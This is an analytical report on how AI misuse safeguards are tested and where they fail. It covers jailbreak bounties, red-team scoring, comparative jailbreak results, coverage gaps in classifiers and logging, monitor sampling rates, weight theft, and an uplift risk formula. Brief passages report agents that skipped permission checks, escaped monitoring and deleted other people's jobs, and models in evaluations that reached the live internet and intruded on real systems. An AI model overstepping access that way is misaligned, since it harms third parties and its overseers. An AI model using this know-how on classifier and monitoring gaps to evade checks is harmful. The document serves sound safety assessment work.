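If account bans ran normally during the main test, red-teamers would spend most of their time opening new accounts rather than looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be more volatile. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, the system instead notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use.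 If each ban adds five hours, a red-teamer who worked for 20 hours and triggered six bans has a score of 50 hours.

The penalty for a ban has to reflect the checks that customers actually face when they open an account. If a new account requires only an email address, a ban may delay the attacker by a few minutes, and the developer should claim almost no benefit from it.

An ordinary test would make patching look less effective than it is. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. An attacker has to spend time acting on each answer, so they may get only a few useful ones before a jailbreak stops working. A red-teamer doesn't have to act on the answers and could get through the entire set of test requests in an afternoon. The test therefore applies the patch after 24 hours or after a fixed number of fulfilled requests,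 whichever comes first. The example uses three requests, assuming experts judge that a novice could benefit from at most three in a day.

If red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer will have few chances to observe patching. It can then create several variants of one successful jailbreak and give them to different red-teamers, so that the estimate depends less on a single lucky find.

### Anthropic's bounty

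Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past its biological classifiers. It runs the programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, and pays smaller amounts for techniques that work on only some questions. Testers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a version of the model where Anthropic can monitor their attempts. On average, more than 100 testers have been active each month since May 2025. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before making significant changes to its classifiers.

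Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies likewise distinguishes a one-off lapse from a method that consistently yields accurate, harmful information. Anthropic accepts that its expectation could be wrong, since an attacker might obtain a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. It has less confidence in its safeguards in that case.

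In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had learned of jailbreaks from its bounty and from other outside red-teamers, and had fixed all but the most recent. It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. It had earlier predicted that highly effective ones would be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days. Firms it hires to search hidden parts of the internet had found none circulating privately, but Anthropic concedes that they may not have got into the places where people share them.

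Anthropic had planned to review past conversations to spot jailbreaks in use and estimate how often people discover them, which could have helped fill this gap. It has since given this work lower priority because it did not find the results actionable enough. Its record is therefore better evidence about jailbreaks shared on the public internet than about those that attackers keep private.

### Can eight questions represent a domain?

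Testers in the bounty are allowed only eight questions, all about biology. Eight varied questions may be enough to identify a universal jailbreak, since a technique that gets informative answers to all of them probably works on many others. A short list also limits how much dangerous material the company hands out.

The bounty is much less useful for finding gaps. Anthropic gives testers questions that its classifiers would block, so nobody can discover a harmful question that the classifiers miss. AISI has found such gaps in its own tests, where some models answered certain harmful requests within a category without any jailbreak. Eight questions also cannot cover each stage of several different attacks in realistic proportions, which Clymer and colleagues require of a representative set. None of the eight concerns chemistry, although Anthropic relies on the same kind of classifier to prevent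 help with chemical weapons.

A developer could use a short list of requests for the public bounty and try each successful technique on a much larger private set. It should also submit the private set to the model without any technique, to find requests that already get past the safeguards.

Anthropic grades the testers' answers automatically. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the company's classifiers, used a grader that checked how many topics from a rubric an answer covered, and whether it showed technical depth and gave concrete steps. Such a grader can handle far more submissions than a panel of biologists. But, like the rubric in Anthropic's planning trial, it can give a high score to an answer that contains a fatal mistake, so it will probably count some useless answers as successes.

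### OpenAI, Google and the outside tests

Developers describe their safeguards so differently that their reports are hard to compare. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an older commentary on these reports, judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, though neither had made a complete safety case. It found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report.

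Outsiders have since tested newer models from OpenAI and Google. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared four leading models under identical conditions. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them all against each model. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

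| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The ranking is strong evidence that some companies have neglected defences their competitors already use. It is weaker evidence that the top two models are secure, because FAR.AI built its attacks from published techniques and deliberately left some out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety". The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and they measure how hard the search is rather than a market price.

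Anthropic may also have known something about FAR.AI's methods in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the company's newer classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank FAR.AI, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, for attacking various versions of the system. Such help improves the safeguards, but a later test by the same organisation may be less demanding than a test by one that hadn't helped.

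### AISI's findings across systems

AISI has a longer record than FAR.AI, and its experts also develop new attacks. The Trends Report came out in December 2025 and draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its best-known comparison is between two unnamed systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. Experts got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

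This shows that developers can make their safeguards much harder to get past, but two systems are too few to establish an industry trend. AISI found that other recent systems could still be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even within a single model, safeguards were often much easier to get past in other domains than in biology. An assessor therefore cannot treat a good result on biological requests as evidence that the safeguards also work on cyberattack requests. AISI also found models with openly released weights particularly hard to protect.

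A more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, so a developer should not assume that a new model will be as hard to attack as the last one.

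AISI and Anthropic give different impressions of how useful a jailbroken model is. AISI says the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. Anthropic says that most of the jailbreaks it has learned of seem to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially. Both may be right, since AISI was looking for strong jailbreaks and Anthropic was describing whatever its testers found. But Anthropic bases its view on limited testing, and an assessor should not assume that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers without measuring the effect.

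### What a clean test proves

Suppose safeguards withstand all n attempts to get past them. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher p would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

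All 1,000 of FAR.AI's random attacks on Claude Fable 5 failed, so the upper bound on the success rate of attacks of that kind is about 0.3%. A success rate below that bound can still be a risk, because an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak and can automate the search for it. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 1,000 attacks would still find no jailbreak 37% of the time, while someone who ran 5,000 attacks would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one.

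The bound is very loose when the sample is small. If Anthropic's eight questions were a random sample from the whole domain, a technique that failed on all eight could still work on up to 31% of the domain's questions.

The assumption of independence also fails for real attackers. They learn from each refusal and build on whatever partly worked, so their chance of success tends to rise over time. FAR.AI's results suggest that expertise can have a large effect. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. A tester who ran only the random attacks would have underestimated the experts' success rate by a factor of more than 25.

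Attempts can also be too similar. A thousand small variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single attempt. A developer that reports its safeguards withstood 100,000 prompts has therefore shown little unless it also explains how many different approaches the prompts represent.

One remedy is to count people instead of prompts. Suppose that 20 skilled red-teamers work separately for 40 hours each, adapting their attacks freely, and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed in 40 hours is then about 14%. This is much looser than the 3/n bound from thousands of prompts, but it applies to the kind of attacker the developer is worried about. It does not cover people who are more skilled or who spend 400 hours trying.

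### How a test can mislead

Badly paid red-teamers will give up early, and the developer will mistake their lack of interest for strong safeguards. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and dropping contractors who perform much worse than their peers. Red-teamers should not own shares in the company, because a successful attack could delay a profitable release. Anthropic's maximum payment is higher than the budget of the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example, which is a good sign. But a tester might work for months without finding anything that qualifies, and someone who does find a jailbreak could sell it elsewhere. The developer in the example buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

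Safeguards can also become tuned to the people who test them. Anthropic can train on its bounty hunters' attempts, which fixes real vulnerabilities. But if the same people then try the same eight questions again and fail, this is partly because the classifiers have adapted to their habits. Clymer and colleagues would let the developer train on the red team's attempts only as part of the routine patching that will continue after release. A new team with unfamiliar questions would provide a further check.

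The tested system may differ from the one customers use. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the final version could be much stronger or only slightly stronger. An assessor should record which versions of the model and classifiers each test covered. If the released system differs, the developer needs to show that the changes did not make the safeguards easier to get past. The developer also needs evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers.

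Releasing a model exposes its safeguards to far more people than any red team can include. If each person who searches seriously has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a team of 20 working independently has an 18% chance that at least one member will succeed. With 1,000 such people searching outside the company, at least one success is almost certain. If a hobbyist who means no harm posts the technique online, later attackers don't have to search for it, and the effort measured before release overstates what they need until the developer fixes the hole.

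## Finding the routes on which the protocol does not apply

A test of the safeguards covers only the requests that pass through them. Even if a red team needs 40 hours to get past the classifiers on the public app, a contractor can misuse the model immediately if their requests never reach those classifiers. A route that bypasses the safeguards in this way is a coverage gap. Zvi writes that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance they had avoided them altogether rather than found a jailbreak.

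To find these gaps, an assessor lists every route by which anyone can get output from the model. The assessor then checks that, on each route, the required safeguards run and the developer keeps usable records.

### Listing the routes

It is safer to start from the model weights and work outwards than to start from a list of products, because products are the routes the developer already thinks about. The assessor can identify which machines hold a copy of the weights, which services can send requests to those machines, which accounts and keys work on those services, who holds them, and who vetted those people.

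The inventory also needs to include every variant of the model. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, has separate entries for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and for Claude Gov, a version for government customers.

In the table below, the API is the connection other companies' software uses to access the model, and cloud resale means another company sells access to the model on its own computing service.

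| Route | Who can use it | How protection can fail | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Anyone with an account | A new feature sends requests around the classifiers | Every feature, including file uploads |
| API | Businesses and their customers | The developer does not know the end users | An ordinary paid account |
| Cloud resale | The reseller's customers | Classifiers do not run there, or logs stay with the reseller | An account bought from the reseller |
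| Fine-tuning | Customers who train their own version | Training weakens refusals, and classifiers do not carry over | A fine-tuned version |
| Exempted customers | Vetted organisations | The developer has turned classifiers off on purpose | Number of people, permitted topics, end date |
| Staff | Employees and their automated jobs | Internal settings bypass safeguards | Staff accounts and unattended jobs |
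| Contractors | People whom vendors hire | Their traffic counts as internal | A vendor account, and the vendor's screening |
| Outside evaluators | Testers with early access | The test requires weaker safeguards | Security of the test environment, end date |
| Stolen weights | The thief | No classifiers, bans or monitoring | Which attackers the security claim covers |
| Released weights | Anyone | The same, permanently | Results for the pre-mitigation model |

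### Checking that the safeguards and logs work

One simple check uses a harmless test phrase that the developer has trained the classifier to block. A tester sends the phrase along each route and confirms that the classifier blocks it, that a record appears in the log, and that the record reaches reviewers. The tester should use the same kind of account as the route's real users. A staff member's account may have different settings from a contractor's, so a test from the wrong account can pass even though the protocol does not apply to the people who use the route.

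Comparing request counts can reveal a route that is missing from the inventory, which test phrases cannot do because nobody will send one along it. Suppose the servers that run the model answered 10 million requests in a day and the classifiers screened 9.6 million. The remaining 400,000 went by some other route, and the developer has to find out which.

The assessor should also list every setting that can turn a safeguard off, along with who is responsible for it, why it exists and when it expires. No single setting should turn off both blocking and logging, because the developer would need the log to notice that blocking had stopped.

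Even where monitoring works, it may cover very little of the traffic. According to Zvi, Anthropic's internal monitoring, which mainly looks for misbehaviour by the models themselves, covers all of some kinds of traffic but samples only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the sampling was random and someone's project took 50 such requests, the monitor would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.998^50) of examining at least one of them. An assessor who just marked this route as monitored would greatly overestimate how well it is protected.

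### Eleven months without classifiers

The best-documented coverage gap so far is the missing biology filter on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate the answers for use in training. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, it affected all traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with blocking biological classifiers, until April 2026.

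About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about, who are individuals or small groups seeking a known weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

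The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and switched off logging of their alerts, so no alerts reached a reviewer. Anthropic in effect gave people hired by other companies the treatment meant for trusted insiders. The raw transcripts survived, but someone had to think to search them. A single test phrase sent from a vendor's account in May 2025 would probably have exposed the gap within a day.

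### What the search of old transcripts could show

After Anthropic learned of the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent on the platforms during those months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Readers can calculate the size of the red-teaming group by subtraction from a breakdown in The Next Web.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number flagged | Number staff read |
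|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | At least 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. They read all 62 transcripts in the last group, so sampling error does not affect that result. The result for the red-teaming group depends on a sample of 30.

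Suppose that K of the 378 red-teaming transcripts contained real misuse. The chance that a random sample of 30 includes none of them is C(378 − K, 30) / C(378, 30), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This chance is 5.2% for K = 34 and 4.8% for K = 35. Finding no misuse in the sample therefore rules out 35 or more cases at 95% confidence, but not 34, which is 9% of the group. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − 0.05^(1/30), gives a slightly higher figure of 9.5% because it does not account for the readers never drawing the same transcript twice.

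The sample was too small even if far fewer than 34 transcripts were bad. If five had been bad, the sample would have missed all of them 66% of the time. If only one had been bad, staff would have had to read 360 of the 378 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it. A small team could probably have read all 378 in a few days, which is little work for a company trying to establish whether anyone had sought help with a biological weapon.

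The red-teaming group's transcripts also deserved the closest reading. A red-teamer's job is to ask dangerous questions, so if someone had taken the job because they wanted the answers, their transcripts would have looked like assigned work. The 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams raise a similar concern about insiders, though far fewer people could have exploited the gap that way.

### What the flagging model may have missed

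The staff could not learn from flagged transcripts what Claude Sonnet 5 had failed to flag. If there were m cases of misuse, and the model flagged each one independently with probability s, the chance that it flagged none would be (1 − s)^m. If s were 90%, the chance of missing two cases would be only 1%. But a careful attacker would split a project into questions that each look like ordinary biology. If the model had only a 5% chance of flagging each such case, there would still be a 5% chance of no flags after 58 cases.

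Zvi reports that a second automated filter in Anthropic's internal monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help little. If staff read 3,000 exchanges and found nothing, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% were harmful, which still allows 133,000 harmful exchanges out of 133 million. A better test would be for experts to write realistic, disguised examples of misuse, mix them into the old traffic and count how many the model flags. This would give an estimate of s. Without that estimate, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no skilled attacker got through. As The Next Web describes it, the instruction to the model covered only biological content, so the search may also have missed help with chemical weapons.

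A search can also miss part of the record. When Anthropic reviewed its past cyber evaluations, it found that models had been able to reach the live internet from tests meant to be isolated. Zvi puts the number of such runs at 141,006, three of which led to intrusions on real organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic later found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

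Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found all four known incidents again. This is a useful but weak check on the method, because the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches only 47% of incidents, and the search's designers knew what the four looked like.

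### Why the February verdict changed

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap on the feedback platforms increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason is weaker than it seems because someone with thousands of exchanges over the year could have spread a long project across many short conversations. A search that grouped the transcripts by person would have been more informative.

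The rarity of attackers is a better reason. At Righetti's central rate of 0.03 attempts a year per million people able to make a dangerous virus, 50,000 contractors would make 0.0015 attempts a year, or about one every 670 years, even if all of them had the ability. This estimate treats the contractors as a random group, which would be wrong if an attacker had sought the job in order to get access. But that attacker would also have needed to know or guess that the classifiers were off.

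So Anthropic is probably right that the gap led to no harm, and it was also right to change its assessment. Its February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "Very low but not negligible". That report, The Next Web notes, had not considered the feedback platforms at all. Anthropic now says the risk in February was low rather than very low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the current rating as low but not negligible. (Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low in August, for different reasons.)

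The rating is higher because the gap casts doubt on the rest of the inventory. A company that can overlook a route with 50,000 people on it for eleven months has probably overlooked others. Anthropic accepts this and says the discovery makes it think similar problems are more likely.

Other failures came to light in ways that support that view. An outsider's tip revealed that contractors were using a key they should not have had. Anthropic reviewed its cyber evaluations again only after events at OpenAI, and it found the fourth cyber incident while preparing files for someone else. It noticed a set of unmonitored agents (AI systems working on a long task by themselves) because they accidentally deleted other people's jobs. None of these discoveries came from a routine check for coverage gaps. An assessor should therefore treat the number of known gaps as a minimum and add an allowance for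 those not yet found.

### The contractors' key

In April 2026, a tip arrived about an API key, the credential that software presents when it sends requests to a model. According to The Next Web, a security flaw had let a handful of people at data-labeling companies obtain the key and use models that their work did not involve. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without classifiers to block biological misuse.

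Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. The company deserves credit for responding quickly, but the exposure had begun weeks before the tip. An assessor should record the whole time a route was open, including the response time as only the last part.

According to Zvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. He agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and worries more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. The new model may have some of the original's dangerous capabilities and none of its safeguards. A few weeks of unfiltered access could lead to harm long after the developer cancels the key. The inventory should list bulk copying as a risk on every route where the classifiers are off,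 and the developer should look for unusual volumes of requests as well as dangerous requests.

### Staff and outside testers

Employees often have good reasons to work without the usual safeguards, such as measuring what the pre-mitigation model can do, but the weaker settings can spread to work that does not need them. In the case of the deleted jobs, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which, because of old instructions, skipped the usual permission checks and also escaped monitoring. The inventory should therefore list automated jobs that inherit a person's access, since a list of people alone would have left out these agents.

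Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Some internal routes therefore remain unmonitored, and an assessor would need a list of them. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Outside evaluators pose the same problem, but on machines the developer does not control. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, because the cyber incidents took place in other organisations' test environments. A commitment gives less assurance than a check, so the developer can also limit each evaluator's access to the models being tested and the dates of the test, and confirm afterwards that the access has ended.

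### Deliberate exemptions

Some customers, such as vaccine laboratories, have legitimate questions that the classifiers would block. In October 2024, Anthropic first set out a plan to judge applicants for exemptions by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work (Anthropic, 2026). This vetting would compensate for the weaker safeguards. The company's February Risk Report lists manual vetting of exempted users among its protections.

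Exemptions that the developer grants to vetted users need their own entry in the estimate, even though they are deliberate. Each one removes a safeguard, and vetting makes misuse by those users less likely but not impossible.

Suppose a developer exempts from its protocol up to 10,000 people at one life-sciences company, 300 researchers elsewhere and some government users with security clearances. The assessor should count people rather than contracts, because the company's single contract could cover more than 30 times as many people as the exemptions for individual researchers. The developer may have vetted the company carefully but know nothing about most of its employees. The government checks each person it clears much more closely, but the developer has to rely on the government's judgement and may not be able to see what those users ask.

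At Righetti's rate, 10,000 people with the ability to make a dangerous virus would produce about 0.0003 attempts a year. Vetting might reduce this further. Two considerations push the other way:

- The figure leaves out outsiders who steal a login. If thieves obtained 1% of the accounts in a year, 100 exempt logins would be in strangers' hands. Most thieves would be after something else, but a person planning an attack might buy one.
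- People who want to misuse the model have a reason to seek exempt positions, so the base rate for ordinary scientists may be too low.

The risk from removing the classifiers also depends on the users' expertise. A trained virologist needs less help with a known weapon than a novice does, so removing the classifiers adds less risk from known weapons. It could add more risk from new and worse weapons, because the attackers Anthropic has in mind for those are teams with expert backing.

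The developer can reduce the risk without ending the exemption. It can unblock only the topics the customer works on, keep logging and offline monitoring on, require a hardware key at login, and make each exemption expire unless someone renews it. The assessor should credit each measure in the estimate only if a check on the exempt accounts shows that it works.

### Theft of the weights

Because the deployment safeguards do not apply to stolen weights, the assessor needs to know how hard the weights would be to steal for different kinds of attackers. A statement that the weights are secure means little unless it specifies which attackers they are secure against.

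The exclusions can be large. According to the policy's version history, Anthropic amended a footnote in May 2025 so that its ASL-3 security standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Before that, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, but Zvi reports that the August Risk Report still relies on ASL-3 precautions and treats nation-state attacks as out of scope. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which weight theft would add no significant catastrophic risk even if malicious insiders had high levels of access.

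Anthropic's 2024 plan gives an example of protection against lesser attackers. Access to the weights is temporary and requires a written justification, a hardware device and authorisation from more than one person. The plan also includes simulated attacks by outside specialists and decoy weights that set off an alarm if stolen. A developer can test all of these controls, and an assessor should ask for the results, because a plan alone is not evidence that the controls work.

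Excluding an attacker from the security claim leaves the risk from that attacker unmeasured. This is a serious omission for states, since several of them probably maintain weapons programmes. One reply, which is roughly Anthropic's position on well-resourced attackers, is that a state with a weapons programme can already make known weapons, so a stolen model would change little. Zvi objects that making a difficult task much easier matters even for people who could have done it anyway. The reply is even weaker for novel weapons, where Anthropic is less confident that its models add little.

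For each excluded attacker, the assessor should assume that theft could succeed and return to the estimate of what the pre-mitigation model could enable. The assessor can lower the resulting figure to account for the likelihood of an attempt, but not for the strength of the classifiers. The assessor should also consider that a state that steals a model may lose control of its copy, possibly to attackers with far fewer resources.

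### Released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Rapid response no longer works either, because a corrected version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded.

The developer may also run the same model on its own service with classifiers and bans. Tests of that service don't cover the downloaded copies, so the inventory needs a separate entry for each route. The downloaded copies keep their refusal training, but it deserves almost no credit because people have cheaply removed it from earlier open models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, and the assessor can give it some credit if experts have tried and failed to restore the missing knowledge by further training.

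The estimate for released weights therefore depends almost entirely on what the model could enable without safeguards, including after other people have improved it. It also has to cover a much longer period than an estimate for a hosted model, because people will still have the weights when better tools and training methods become available. A developer can close a coverage gap it discovers in a hosted model but not in released weights, so before publishing them it has to be confident that the model would be acceptably safe with the gap open permanently.

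## Calculating the risk that remains

An assessor can estimate the residual risk by combining the estimated harm a model could enable, the results of testing its safeguards, and the list of access routes those safeguards do not cover. Some cases need no arithmetic. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model would save, an attacker gains nothing from using the model. If getting past them takes only ten minutes, they barely reduce the risk. Clymer and colleagues devised a formula, which they call an uplift model, for the cases in between.

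### The uplift model

Take one attempt by a person who works on it for a time t. Let p(t) be the chance that the attempt succeeds and D the expected damage if it does. The attempt's expected damage is then D × p(t). Attackers differ in how long they persist, so the assessor averages p(t) over f(t), the distribution of persistence. With a attempts a year, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

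The assessor works this out for a world without the AI model (R_none) and for a world with the safeguarded model (R_post), using a different success curve p(t) for each. The uplift is the difference:

U = R_post − R_none

Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the persistence of attackers and the success curve without the AI model. They also use the results of capability tests to estimate the curve for the pre-mitigation model, p_pre(t).

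The curve for the safeguarded model comes from the red team's results. Suppose an attacker makes Q useful requests a day. With the pre-mitigation model, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r), the time needed to get past them for r requests, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this formula, safeguards never make an attack impossible. They use up the attacker's time, and some attackers give up before they succeed.

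The paper's equation 2, which gives the risk without the AI model, contains a misprint. It uses the pre-mitigation curve instead of p_none(t), which the paper defines for a world without the model. The example below uses the correct curve. The printed version would compare the safeguarded model with the unsafeguarded one, so the uplift could never be above zero and every AI model would appear harmless.

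### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 10 attempts a year, and the safeguards cost each attacker three months.

| Attacker stops after | Share of attempts | Success, no AI model | Success, pre-mitigation model | Success, safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
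| Expected successes a year | | 0.016 | 0.091 | 0.045 |

The last column comes from shifting the pre-mitigation curve three months later. People who stop after one month never get past the safeguards. Those who persist for six months get three months of useful help, which gives them a 0.5% chance of success. Those who persist for twelve months get nine months of help and a 3% chance. The expected number of successes is 10 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.03) = 0.045 a year.

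Without safeguards, the AI model would add 0.091 − 0.016 = 0.075 successes a year. With them, it adds 0.045 − 0.016 = 0.029, so the safeguards remove about 61% of the added risk. If each success caused $500 million of damage, the remaining added risk would be $14.5 million of expected damage a year.

The most patient attackers make only a tenth of the attempts but account for two thirds of the expected successes against the safeguarded model. Making misuse harder for people who give up within a month would therefore do little to reduce the remaining risk.

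### Why the average delay is not enough

The example gives every attacker a three-month delay. Suppose instead that half find a jailbreak immediately and the other half need six months. The average delay is still three months, but the expected number of successes rises to 0.056 and the uplift to 0.040, because the attackers who get through at once add more risk than the slower ones remove. An assessor should therefore put the full distribution of red-team results into the formula, not just their average.

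That calculation needed a correction to the formula. With a six-month delay, someone who persists for six months has no time left to use the AI model, so the formula puts their chance of success at zero, even though it would be 0.2% without the model. If all attackers faced this delay, the formula would give a negative uplift, which would mean that releasing the model makes the world safer by wasting attackers' time. That could happen, but a developer should not rely on it, because attackers can ignore a model that isn't helping them. It is safer to use the higher of the chances with and without the model for each length of attempt. The uplift with a six-month delay is then 0.005.

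The timing of the delay also matters. An attacker who spends three months finding a universal jailbreak faces no further delay afterward. If rapid patching instead makes attackers spend a month on evasion for every month of useful help, an attacker who works for six months still loses three, but one who works for twelve months loses six. The uplift then falls to between 0.014 and 0.020, depending on what attackers who work for one month can do with two weeks of help.

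### Adding the failure of the protocol

So far, every attempt has met working safeguards. Let q be the share of attempts that meet none, because the attacker uses a coverage gap or stolen weights, for example. Those attempts have the pre-mitigation chance of success, and the uplift becomes

U = (1 − q) × 0.029 + q × 0.075

If q is 10%, the uplift is 0.0336. Suppose the developer has set a limit of 0.03 extra successes a year. The AI model is over that limit, but would appear to be within it if the assessor left out protocol failure. The uplift reaches the limit when q is (0.03 − 0.029) / (0.075 − 0.029), or about 2.2%.

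The assessor has to estimate q as a share of attempts, which can differ greatly from the share of traffic. A gap that affects 1% of requests could account for far more than 1% of attempts if attackers know about it, and for almost none if they do not. The estimate should also allow for gaps nobody has found, since Anthropic discovered several of its own by accident. It should exclude jailbreaks that the red team's results already cover, to avoid counting the same failure twice.

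### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false, but that an assessor can make all of them conservative, meaning that they err towards overestimating the risk.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Likely error in the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | An attacker gets a full plan in one session, or a cyberattack takes hours | Too low |
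| The number of attempts is fixed and they are spread evenly over the year | The AI model attracts new attackers, or a public jailbreak prompts many attempts at once | Too low |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks, or one attempt alerts the authorities | Either way |
| The AI model affects risk only through the time an attack takes | It increases the damage, or monitoring leads to arrests | Too low for damage, too high for arrests |
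| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They avoid blocked requests, or give up after a refusal | Too low if they adapt, too high if they give up |
| Attackers need a fixed number of requests a day | They collect many answers before a patch | Too low |

The calculation's most serious weakness is probably that it fixes the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and none accounted for most of it across the nine, so a calculation that holds attempts and damage constant will miss part of the effect. In the worked example, if the safeguarded model's release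 raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the uplift would be 15 × 0.0045 − 0.016 = 0.0515, well over the limit even with every safeguard working.

If each attempt keeps the same chance of success, links between attempts change how the harm is distributed but not the expected number of successes. With 0.045 expected successes a year and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 4.4%. If successes always came in threes because attackers shared a jailbreak, the chance would be only 1.5%, but each bad year would be three times worse. The expected number of successes rises if sharing a jailbreak makes later attempts easier.

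Assuming that attackers keep to the same requests ignores other sources of help. A person whose question Claude refuses can try a textbook or another company's less protected model, then return to Claude for the questions that only it can answer. This shortens the delay, so the formula underestimates the risk. The red team is free to start with the easiest requests, which partly compensates for this.

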